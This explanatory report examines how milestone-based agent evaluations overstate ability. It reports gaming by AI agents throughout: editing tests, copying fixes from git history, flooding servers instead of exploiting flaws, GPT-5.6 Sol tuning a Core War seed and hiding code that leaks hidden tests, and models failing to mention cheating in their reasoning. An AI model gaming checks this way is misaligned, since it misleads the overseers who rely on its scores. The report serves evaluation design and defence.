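| CVE-Bench, internal version | Overloaded the server | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. On SWE-bench, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, and the 2,490 attempts included two successful lookups and five hollow fixes, or about 0.1% and 0.2%. Many of the attempts must have failed, so both kinds of unearned pass made up a larger share of the passes. The logs are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

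The higher rate on CVE-Bench probably reflects the tasks more than the models. The internal version has only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so one badly written check can produce many unearned passes.

Most of the attempts that CAISI saw failed. Besides guessing flags, seven models edited a practice copy of the target's source code, apparently to weaken the real server. On SWE-bench, all five models edited the tests on at least one task, and o4-mini did so eight times. This never helped, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. According to NIST, models have successfully changed tests or scoring code in evaluations run by the organisation METR, so the low success rate is due in large part to how the evaluator sets up the task.

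Some of the tricks that failed might have passed a milestone. Weakening the practice copy is useless if the verifier checks only the real server. But a designer could easily add an earlier milestone such as "the agent's attack works on the practice copy", which an agent could pass by removing the copy's protections. The agent would then get partial credit even though its attack failed against the real server.

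### What a prepared state gives away

The starting state prepared for each sub-task can reveal the answer or do some of the agent's work.

The first problem often arises because evaluators build the starting state from a finished solution. A SWE-bench task is, roughly, software in which people have already fixed a bug, with the files rolled back to the version before the fix. But the version-control program git keeps a record of earlier and later versions, and agents can read it unless someone removes it. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 viewed later versions in this record, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and found a few recurring problems, the most prominent being access to the reference solution through git history.

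In the sales task, an evaluator might prepare the "compute" sub-task by copying the folder from a completed run and deleting the email. If the total is still in the working file, every agent that can read the file will pass. An evaluator who tests eight milestones separately could make this mistake in any of them.

The second problem, a prepared state that supplies too much, is harder to spot because the state is supposed to contain the results of earlier work. It supplies too much when it contains something an agent wouldn't have after passing the earlier milestones itself. For example, a file might contain four labelled figures and an empty cell marked "total". The agent should have the figures, but the empty cell also reveals the next step.

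*The Agent's First Day* (2026) shows how much such help can be worth, at least on one task. The agent had to read population densities from images, calculate costs and exposure, and pick the best set of channels:

| Help | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| The correct population data | 0.62 |
| The advice to treat it as a knapsack problem | 0.85 |

A knapsack problem involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Naming the method raised the score more than supplying the correct data did. When told the method, the agent applied it to its own wrong data, so it scored 0.85 for using the right method but still gave a wrong answer. An evaluator who leaves a half-written knapsack program in the folder to set up a later sub-task gives away the same information, probably without thinking of it as a hint.

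### Extra access in a hacking test

Even in an undivided task, the starting state can give the agent too much help by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulated company network. The agents started on a separate machine, with no login details for the company's systems, and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research department.

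AISI intended the agents to break into one of the outer machines first. But Help Net Security, citing AISI's technical paper, reports that a badly configured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without compromising any outer machine. The models skipped a stage that the test was supposed to include, but they did nothing improper, because disguising connections takes some skill and a real attacker would use such a flaw too.

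Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, cites AISI's statement that the models had unintentionally started from a position of assumed compromise, security testers' term for a test that begins as if the attacker were already inside. From there, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth.

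AISI still concluded that both models can, on their own, compromise a simulated network with strong defences and no known route in. But it says a real attacker would face barriers including getting initial access, the models' safeguards, which AISI had switched off, and a security team monitoring the network. It plans to remove the extra access from future versions and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

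That reading seems right. In effect, the router error gave the agents a prepared state for everything after the break-in. With the same uniform prior that DeepMind used for its failures, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate from that state above about 75%. Its chance of finishing from outside, by the intended route, is that rate multiplied by its chance of getting in. These runs provide almost no evidence about its chance of getting in, so its chance of finishing from outside could be close to zero or close to one.

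### Submissions that return information

Højmark and colleagues used a tool that automatically compared the agent's submission at each milestone with the correct answer. This makes grading easy, but the instructions have to specify which intermediate results to submit, which reveals part of the plan. They acknowledge that this rules out tasks in which the hard part is deciding how to proceed.

If the tool also tells the agent whether it was right, the agent can keep guessing. With 12 possible answers and no repeats, its chance of passing is 25% after three tries and 100% after twelve. More detailed feedback makes guessing much easier. Suppose a tool in the sales task answers "too high" or "too low". An agent that knows only that the total is a whole number between one and a million can find the correct figure, 160,000, in at most 20 tries by halving the range each time, without opening a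 spreadsheet.

Feedback also helps agents that aren't guessing. Say an agent extracts the right figures 70% of the time. When a tool rejects a wrong answer, the agent finds and corrects its mistake half the time, which raises its pass rate to 85%. The relevant rate for the company is still 70%, because nobody there tells the agent that the figures are wrong before it emails the total. The agent does real work to earn the extra 15 points, but that work depends on feedback that only the test provides.

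### Sub-tasks checked in isolation

The last shortcut, which requires no leak or feedback, is available when an evaluator tests one sub-task, accepts the pass, and then starts the next from a clean state.

In a hypothetical task with two milestones, an agent passes the first by real work in 20% of runs. In another 30%, it takes a shortcut that satisfies the verifier but leaves an unusable result. When it starts from a correct state prepared in advance, it passes the second milestone half the time.

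The evaluator sees a pass rate of 50% at each milestone and multiplies them to get 25%. But only the 20% of runs with a sound result can continue, and half of those finish, so the true success rate is 10%. Here is what happens to 100 runs:

| | Real work at milestone 1 | Shortcut at milestone 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass milestone 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Would finish, if each continued from a clean state | 10 | 15 | 25 |
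| Finish from their own results | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Starting the second sub-task from a clean state repairs the 30 ruined runs. If the evaluator instead starts it from the agent's own results, 40% of the starting states are sound and 60% are useless. The pass rate at the second milestone is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and multiplying the two milestone pass rates gives the correct result, 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

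More generally, let a be the rate of real passes at the first milestone, s the rate of shortcuts, b the pass rate at the second milestone after a real pass, and c the pass rate there after a shortcut. The product estimate is (a + s)b, while the true rate is ab + sc, so the estimate is too high by s(b − c). If the shortcut leaves a correct result, as copying the right total from an old email does, c equals b and the estimate correctly predicts how often the agent finishes, but it still overstates the agent's ability to add.

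If the shortcut leaves nothing usable, c is zero and the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + s/a, which is 2.5 in the example. If an agent does the real work only 2% of the time but takes the shortcut as often as before, the factor is 16, and the evaluator would report 16% instead of 1%.

In real software projects, code that passes today's tests can cause trouble later. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 98 milestones from the histories of seven real projects. An agent works through a series of milestones, keeping its code from one to the next. Leading models score above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best score in this continuous setting was 38%, and no model fully completed more than about 13% of the milestones. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate but increasingly broke things that had worked before.

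Deng and colleagues warn that isolated tests let agents take shortcuts that pass the immediate tests but make the code harder to maintain. Shortcuts probably account for only part of the drop, since accidental bugs also accumulate and a long project is harder to keep track of. A clean starting state hides both kinds of defect, so the distinction hardly matters when forecasting whether the agent will finish.

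Starting from the agent's own results can also give a wrong estimate, especially when few runs pass the first milestone. In the two-milestone example, if the evaluator has only five passing runs to continue from, there is an 8% chance that all five used shortcuts, which would make the estimate zero. The method also needs a reliable check at the last milestone, because an agent that can fake the final result will appear to succeed wherever it starts.

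It doesn't correct the other uses of milestones either. In complete runs with two equally weighted milestones, this agent's partial-credit score is 0.30, but would be 0.15 if only real work counted. The agent actually does the first sub-task only a fifth of the time, and it does the second sub-task half the time when it has something sound to work with. But a developer who sees pass rates of 50% and 20% will conclude that the second sub-task is the bottleneck.

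## Which alternative routes are shortcuts, how common are they, and how far do they move scores?

An agent that departs from the chosen milestones may be taking a shortcut, or it may have found a good solution that the designer didn't think of. Evaluators disagree about which departures count as shortcuts, which is partly why published rates of cheating range from under 1% to about 80%. For one recent model, the main result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how evaluators treated suspect runs.

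### Two opposite errors

A verifier can pass an agent that took a shortcut or fail one that did valid work. In the sales task, it might pass an agent that copied the total from an old email, or fail one that added up the figures without saving them. Tightening a check to prevent the first error often makes the second more likely.

AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, has a rule against guessing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some agents raised their scores by guessing from common patterns anyway. Others, such as Claude Opus 4.1, lost points because they sometimes found the right information but left the answer blank when they weren't sure it was enough.

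Researchers have measured the two errors on separate sets of runs. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI examined only passes, while Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 failures from five benchmarks. Two models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

The checker wrongly rejected a completed task in 16 of the 150 runs (10.7%). Eight of these were in OSWorld, where the agent reached a valid result by a path the checker did not account for. Five were in WebArena, including one in which the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. Another seven failures (4.7%) came from broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data. WorkArena, which checks records in a business database, had no wrong verdicts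 in 24 runs.

These figures depend on the judge. On the 104 runs that every judge labelled, the share of wrong verdicts, including broken tasks, ranged from 7.7% according to one model to 20.2% according to one human group.

The two errors pull a success rate in opposite directions. Let p be the recorded success rate, u the share of passes that were unearned, and f the share of failures that were sound work. The corrected rate is

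p(1 − u) + (1 − p)f

If u and f are both 10%, the correction looks like this:

| Recorded success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

Strong agents pass many runs, so unearned passes affect their scores most. Wrongly failed runs have the largest effect on weak agents, but the table probably overstates the correction for them, because a weak agent's failed runs are less likely to be sound work.

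The same scorer can give both undeserved credit and undeserved penalties at individual decision points. Peng, Cheng and colleagues report fixing both errors in the scorer for DMAIC-Bench, their test of industrial quality projects. When an agent repeated a word in the name of an analysis, the scorer treated the agent as having held back from running it. This defect affected 18 of 1,261 trials and could earn agents undeserved credit in tasks that test whether they know when to stop. The scorer also counted analyses from an earlier stage as evidence of a wrong turn at a later one, which penalised agents that had done nothing wrong.

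### When a checklist penalises expertise

Medical schools have studied the second error for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations, each with a simulated patient or a practical task. An examiner can score them with a checklist, ticking off each question asked or action taken, or with a global rating of their overall performance. The checklist is much like a set of milestones that an agent can pass in any order.

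*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 practising family doctors. Each interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes, and an examiner scored every interview with both a checklist and a global rating. The practising doctors received the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. A likely reason is that experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and skip questions that a beginner needs to ask.

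That result became a standard argument against checklists, although it comes from 42 people and two stations in one specialty. Two decades later, Wood and Pugh looked for the same pattern at 27 stations of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. They found it at only one station, where ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. They conclude that examiners should choose a method that suits the purpose of the examination. But even their most experienced candidates were still in training, so the study doesn't show how checklists would score doctors with many years of practice.

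The form of the checklist may also matter. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed ultrasound scans of the heart, and both the checklist and the global rating distinguished levels of expertise. The paper suggests that the checklist did well because it scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* finds no single best method but reports growing evidence that ratings of broad areas of competence distinguish skill levels more accurately than checklists do. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who write checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much weight to give each.

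Lists of steps can penalise expertise, but they usually don't. For AI agents, the risk is probably highest when each milestone is pass or fail and the agent is much more capable than the designer expected. Today's agents may already be that much more capable than the ones last year's milestones were written for.

### Three definitions and one awkward case

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside a task's scope, or against its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut or unintended solution. Failed attempts count, and the term doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

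METR (2026), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, uses a similar definition but emphasizes the test environment more. It counts a model as cheating if the model improves its performance by exploiting bugs in that environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

Luo and colleagues first classify the pass rather than the action. They treat a pass as unearned if there is evidence that it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test, and as legitimate otherwise. They call an unearned pass a violation only if the record shows a concrete way of bypassing or misleading the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

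One run they examined shows how these definitions can diverge. In the game Core War, small programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. A task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, asks an agent to write a program that wins often enough against set opponents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one, then read the simulator's source code and found that the random starting positions depended on numbers inside the competing programs. It added a number that had no effect on how its program fought, tried values from 0 to 31, and kept the one whose starting positions gave the best results.

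With three of those values, the program won 24, 40 and 23 of 100 battles against one opponent. Luck alone could produce that spread. If a program with a true win rate of 30% played 32 sets of 100 battles, it would typically win about 39 or 40 battles in its best set.

| Definition | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Whether the task's scope or rules exclude choosing the starting positions | Unclear unless the task mentions it |
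| METR | Whether predictable starting positions count as a bug | Probably cheating |
| Luo and colleagues | Whether the agent knowingly bypassed the evaluation in a way that affected its grade | A violation |

It is uncertain whether the METR result counts as a shortcut, because repeatable starting positions are useful to evaluators, who might call them a feature. Under the third definition, the long search for a lucky number is strong evidence of intent, since the search had no other purpose.

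In another run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to write seven software tests. It wrote seven that worked, but put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the scoring criteria named. Luo and colleagues call the pass unearned, but not a violation. If the instructions never mentioned the file, the AISI and METR definitions wouldn't cover this case. A developer might be happy with the tests in the new file, and then calling the pass unearned would mean rejecting sound work.

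Other studies use broader definitions. *CheatBench* (2026) counts actions that breach the common-sense norms an assignment establishes, even if no rule forbids them. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of hacking tasks, counts failed attempts and probing of the test's infrastructure. It also counts web searches that name the challenge or the competition it came from, even if the agent doesn't then download a solution.

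### Why the purpose of the test matters

Whether a route is a shortcut depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needed that ability to succeed. By that standard, a score can fail to support the claim even if the agent followed every rule.

In one example, the agent had to design an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. It wrote out the best published design, which uses 60 comparisons, and received full marks. The log contained no sign of an independent search. An evaluator learns almost nothing from this result about whether the agent can discover algorithms, though it would please an engineer who needs a sorting network.

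The same distinction applies to dangerous abilities. A test of one skill should credit only the routes that use it. A forecast of real-world harm should count any route that would also work outside the test, however crude. Some of the routes described earlier come out differently:

| Route | Test of one skill | Forecast of real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a server instead of exploiting its flaw | Doesn't count | Counts, if the harm is the server going down |
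| Downloading a walk-through of the practice challenge | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, if real targets have no walk-through |
| Entering a network through a badly configured router | Doesn't count, if the skill is breaking into the outer machines | Counts, to the extent that real networks have the same error |
| Using a sound method the designer didn't foresee | Counts, if it needs the same skill | Counts |

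The purpose of the evaluation also determines which error is worse. A company testing whether its agent can add loses little if the verifier marks a few unusual but correct runs as failures. Someone forecasting harm should worry more about this error, because it makes a dangerous agent look safe.

### How often agents try

AISI ran five models on its hacking tasks in 2026 and used a language model to look for attempted cheating in the logs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, each based on 475 runs:

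| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and suggests that the details of each model's training matter more. The three OpenAI rates are close enough that chance could explain the differences. Five models are also too few to rule out a modest trend.

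The figures are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. But they count attempts, and AISI's staff also read the transcripts behind its published capability results and found that, to their knowledge, no model had improved its result by cheating. CAISI's much lower rate of 0.3% on Cybench doesn't contradict these figures, because it counted only confirmed successes by older models.

The same study shows why intent is hard to establish. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. A definition that requires evidence of a knowing choice will therefore miss some deliberate cheating.

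Shortcut rates also depend heavily on what the test makes available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as exploiting the scoring. The rate was 82.5% in tasks where the same entities appeared in both the training and test data, and 16.3% in tasks where the data contained no real pattern to learn. The rate also fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000.

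The same model can have very different cheating rates on different tests. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, places a temptation such as a leftover answer key in each task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. On another benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. These rates are useful for comparing models on one test, but an evaluator can't apply them to a new set of milestones.

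The share of tasks with an exploit attempt can be high even when the share of runs with one is low. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long programming tasks and found at least one attempted exploit in 15 of them, although no exploit earned any reward. A task counts if any of its runs contains an attempt, so if 5% of runs contain one and each task has 30 runs, about 79% of tasks will count. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as much text as runs without an attempt on the same task.

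### How often a pass is unearned

To label their 3,810 passing runs, Luo and colleagues had one language model judge each run, a second try to overturn the label, and another settle any disagreement. The highest rates came from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents change existing software:

| Model | Tasks compared | Violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 24% |
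| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

The choice of definition matters most for GPT-5.1 Codex, which had almost no violations even though nearly a third of its passes were unearned. From GPT-5.1 Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of violations rises by 66 percentage points, while the rate of all unearned passes rises by 40.

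The percentages are shares of the tasks that the models passed, not of all the tasks they attempted. To compare models from one company, Luo and colleagues used tasks that all of those models except the newest had passed. The newest model's figures cover only the tasks in that set that it also passed. A task counts as a violation if any passing run on it contained one. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the two Fable models had one. This gave Opus 4.7 more chances to commit a violation, so the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is, if anything, understated.

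This denominator can also make an improvement look bigger than it is. When a model stops using a shortcut, it may fail the task, which then drops out of the denominator. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 tasks. Fable 5's violation rate on those 36 was 67%, so the change in tasks explains only about 7 points of the drop from 73% to 11%.

Most of the decline came from agents no longer taking solutions from the version history. Across the five benchmarks, such cases fell from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models, and from 84 to 1 between the two newest OpenAI models. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because the agents didn't all have the same access to the internet or to old versions of the software, and that difference may explain some of it.

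SWE-Bench Pro is also an extreme case. The highest violation rate was 12.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.8% on MCP Atlas, which tests how well agents use online tools. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even on benchmarks with lower rates. For example, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 41 tasks on a test-writing benchmark, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%.

Unearned passes can reverse a comparison. Both Fable models attempted the same 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks once:

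| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 52 (74%) | 36 (51%) |
| Passed with a violation | 39 | 4 |
| Passed without a violation | 13 (19%) | 32 (46%) |

The newer model does much worse than Fable 5 on the usual score, but much better when violations count as failures. The second comparison may understate Fable 5's ability, because it might have solved some of the 39 tasks honestly if it hadn't found a solution first.

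To measure how far a shortcut moves a score, evaluators can run the task again without the shortcut. Shao, Chen and colleagues define inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In the pairs they could compare, inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Those pairs show how large the effect can be where a shortcut exists, but they are a poor guide to the average task.

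### How 87% agreement can mean very little

All of these rates rely on judgements, so agreement between raters matters. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34 (87.2%), but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.25.

The formula for kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, shows why:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

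Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as they actually did. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Second person: unearned | Second person: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: unearned** | 33 | 5 |
| **First person: legitimate** | 0 | 1 |

The first person chose "unearned" for 38 of the 39 runs and the second for 33. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "unearned" in 38/39 × 33/39, or 82.4%, of cases. Both would have said "legitimate" in 1/39 × 6/39, or 0.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 82.8%, and

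κ = (0.872 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.25

The two people's agreement was about four percentage points above chance, out of a possible 17. Almost every run was labelled unearned, so the sample provides very little evidence about whether they can tell a legitimate pass from an unearned one.

A low kappa in such a lopsided sample doesn't prove that the labels are bad either. If one more of the 33 runs had been a clear legitimate pass that both people recognised, agreement would still have been 87.2%, but kappa would have risen to 0.40. Luo and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa of 0.74, which sets chance agreement at 50%. The two human groups in the study by Dong and colleagues agreed slightly less often, on 85.6% of runs, but had a kappa of 0.59 because their labels were more varied, so chance agreement was only about 65%.

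The same person was the harsher judge in all five split cases. This is more informative than either statistic because it suggests that the two people saw the same events but drew the line in different places. The automatic judges matched the human labels in all 31 cases where both people agreed on a finer, three-way label. That is encouraging for the clear cases, but it doesn't cover the disputed ones, where the definition makes a difference.

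### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what can happen to a headline number. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Its researchers detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model they had tested with the same software. They calculated the horizon in three ways:

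| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

A model's score can depend heavily on how cheating runs are counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50%, so a shift like this among the longest tasks can move it a lot. The curve is also fitted to few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol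 cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes within the rules, but may understate what it could do if it stuck to them. Discarding the runs treats the model as if it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is too generous if it mostly cheats when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how often the model satisfies the verifier by any means. That could help forecast harm if the same exploits worked elsewhere, but a flaw in METR's test environment rarely exists outside it.

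METR still assessed the model's risk, using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared rather than the time horizon. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Scoring work at several milestones gives an agent more opportunities for this kind of exploit.

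### Rates for individual milestones

The cheating rates above are for whole tasks, and no published audit appears to report them by milestone. An evaluator can't easily convert whole-task rates into milestone rates. Luo and colleagues examined only runs that passed the whole task, so their data exclude failed runs, where partial credit matters most, such as one in which an agent passes two milestones by cheating and then fails.

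The closest evidence comes from *SpecBench* (2026), which compares how well an agent's program does on visible tests and on hidden tests that require its features to work together. The gap between the two scores grew with program size. An agent can pass many local checks with features that work separately without building the structure that connects them. *SpecBench* calls this gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary bad engineering. Milestones that test one feature at a time would be open to both problems.

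Even a modest rate at each milestone could have a large effect on a product estimate, because clean starting states hide shortcuts that leave nothing usable. If such shortcuts make up a share u of the passes at each of K milestones, the estimate is too high by a factor of

1 / (1 − u)ᴷ

If 10% of passes are unearned, the estimate is about 1.5 times too high with four milestones and 2.3 times too high with eight. If half are unearned, it is 16 times too high with four milestones. A partial-credit score is inflated much less, because the errors add up instead of multiplying. With 10% of passes unearned at every milestone, it would be about 1.1 times too high, regardless of the number of milestones.

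## How can a milestone be made hard to pass without doing the work?

Evaluators can block many known shortcuts by checking results instead of actions, denying the agent access to the verifier, and trying to exploit their own tests before anyone relies on them. Each measure has a drawback, usually that some agents fail a milestone despite sound work.

### Check the result, not the action

In the sales task, an agent can pass the milestone "opened the final March file" by opening all three files. If the milestone instead requires a working file with the four correct March figures, the agent can't pass it just by opening files.

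A milestone's check has to cover everything that matters about the result. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the verifier checks only the waypoints, a driving route through the same places also passes.

A check on the final state can't always show whether the agent did the required work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. In the isolated test environment, an ordinary deletion leaves the same final state, so the evaluator has to redesign the environment or drop the task. Different methods can also produce the same result, as when GPT-4o flooded a server instead of exploiting its flaw. To test one particular skill, the evaluator then also needs evidence from the agent's log.

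### Fix the order only where the task does

OSWorld 2.0 scores only the final state, so an agent can take any valid path. An agent that completes a step and later undoes it gets no credit for that step.

But a check of the final state can miss steps done in the wrong order. Suppose an agent emails the finance manager a wrong total and then the right one, 160,000. A verifier that searches the mailbox for 160,000 will pass the agent, although the manager may already have used the wrong figure. The designer can add a checkpoint that fails if the agent sent any other total, or require the agent to find the right total before emailing it and leave the order of the other steps free.

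### Make later milestones depend on sound earlier ones

An agent gains less by faking a result if the next milestone depends on a real one. In the sales task, the evaluator can change the regional figures for every run and calculate the expected total from them. An agent that copies 160,000 from an old email will then have the wrong total, and an agent that invents four regional figures almost certainly will too.

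In DMAIC-Bench, Peng and colleagues' test of industrial quality projects, a program called a data steward controls access to some of the data. For some analyses, it holds back the next batch until the agent has declared whether the conditions for using it are met. If an agent gets withheld data some other way, its whole score drops to zero. The steward doesn't check whether a declaration is true, so an agent can unlock data with a wrong answer. However, rejecting wrong declarations would reveal the right answer.

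Strict dependence makes the score less useful for diagnosis, because one early mistake removes all later credit. If the verifier wrongly fails an early milestone, the agent also loses credit for the later ones. Under the fault-finding design for the sales task, an agent that did everything the instruction asked scored 0.25 because it never saved a working file.

### Hide the checks but state the rules

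An agent can tailor its work to checks it can see. CAISI suggests adding tests that use different values from the visible ones, which can expose code written only to produce the expected answers. It also advises evaluators to stop agents from editing any file used in scoring and to remove leftovers that reveal the solution.

A hidden check is fair only if it tests a requirement the agent knows about. The company in the running example could secretly rerun the agent's spreadsheet with new figures, but only if the instruction asked for a spreadsheet the manager can reuse. Otherwise the milestone tests whether the agent guessed what the designer wanted.

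CAISI's original instructions for CVE-Bench, its test of exploiting known security flaws, were too loose because they didn't explicitly require the agent to use the named flaw. An agent could flood the server instead without breaking a stated rule. The instructions were also too strict because they limited agents to the files provided. CAISI thought it reasonable for agents to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do.

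The new instructions allow agents to download and inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code. They also state that an attempt will fail if it produces the right outcome without exploiting the flaw, such as through a generic attack that overloads the server.

CAISI recommends stating every rule that evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. If violations are rare, people can find them in the transcripts and discard those runs. If they are common, a model can check every run and mark those with violations as failures. Clearer rules also help reviewers, as CAISI's automated transcript review raised fewer false alarms after the rules were rewritten.

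Rules meant to block shortcuts can also block honest work. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. Agents with open internet access had copied solutions, but they had also read documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers, as a person might. An offline test may therefore understate what an agent could do in practice.

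### Cap the score when something essential fails

In a plain weighted sum, success on minor points can make up for failing at the one thing that mattered. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UniClawBench*, limit this with caps. They add up the points as usual and then apply a maximum:

S = min(w₁m₁ + … + w_K m_K, c)

where c is the lowest cap that applies. In the sales task, a cap of 0.40 for a wrong recipient would cut the score of an agent that emails the correct total to the wrong person from 0.75 to 0.40. An agent that only found the file would keep its 0.25.

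In one UniClawBench task, an agent must provide five images from the Library of Congress that have clear usage rights. It needs a score of 0.90 to pass, but its score can't exceed 0.40 if it simply takes the first five search results, 0.55 if it treats thumbnails as proof that the full images exist, or 0.70 if the rights are unclear. An agent that makes any of these mistakes fails, however well it documents its work.

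A cap lets a single judgement change the score a lot. In the example Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the agent fetched one page of 25 results and accepted images in order until it had five. The grading model wrote that this appeared to break the rule against taking the first five, but it gave a score of 0.65 instead of applying the 0.40 cap. The agent had checked each image, so either score is defensible. A cap works best when graders can't reasonably disagree about whether its condition is met, as with a condition that a message went to the right address.

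After a model playing the user pointed out specific inconsistencies in its files, the agent scored 0.96 on its second attempt. That model could see the agent's visible work and a short status that included the score, but not the grading criteria. Hiding the criteria from the model keeps the agent from learning them directly, but the final score still measures what the agent can do with help from an attentive user.

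### Credit that an agent can collect repeatedly

Milestone credit causes a different problem when an agent can earn it more than once. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a simulated cyclist trained by trial and error to balance and then ride to a goal. In an early version, the cyclist earned reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

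Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves towards a goal 1,000 metres away and loses none for moving back. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. Riding 10 metres forward and 10 metres back earns 10 points per trip, so 101 trips earn 1,010 points, more than riding straight to the goal.

An agent can't raise the partial-credit scores described so far by repeating a milestone, because each milestone counts at most once. It can if developers reward it every time it reaches a milestone, for example during training. If saving the working file earns 0.25 each time, an agent can save and delete the file repeatedly until it has 1.0, without sending an email.

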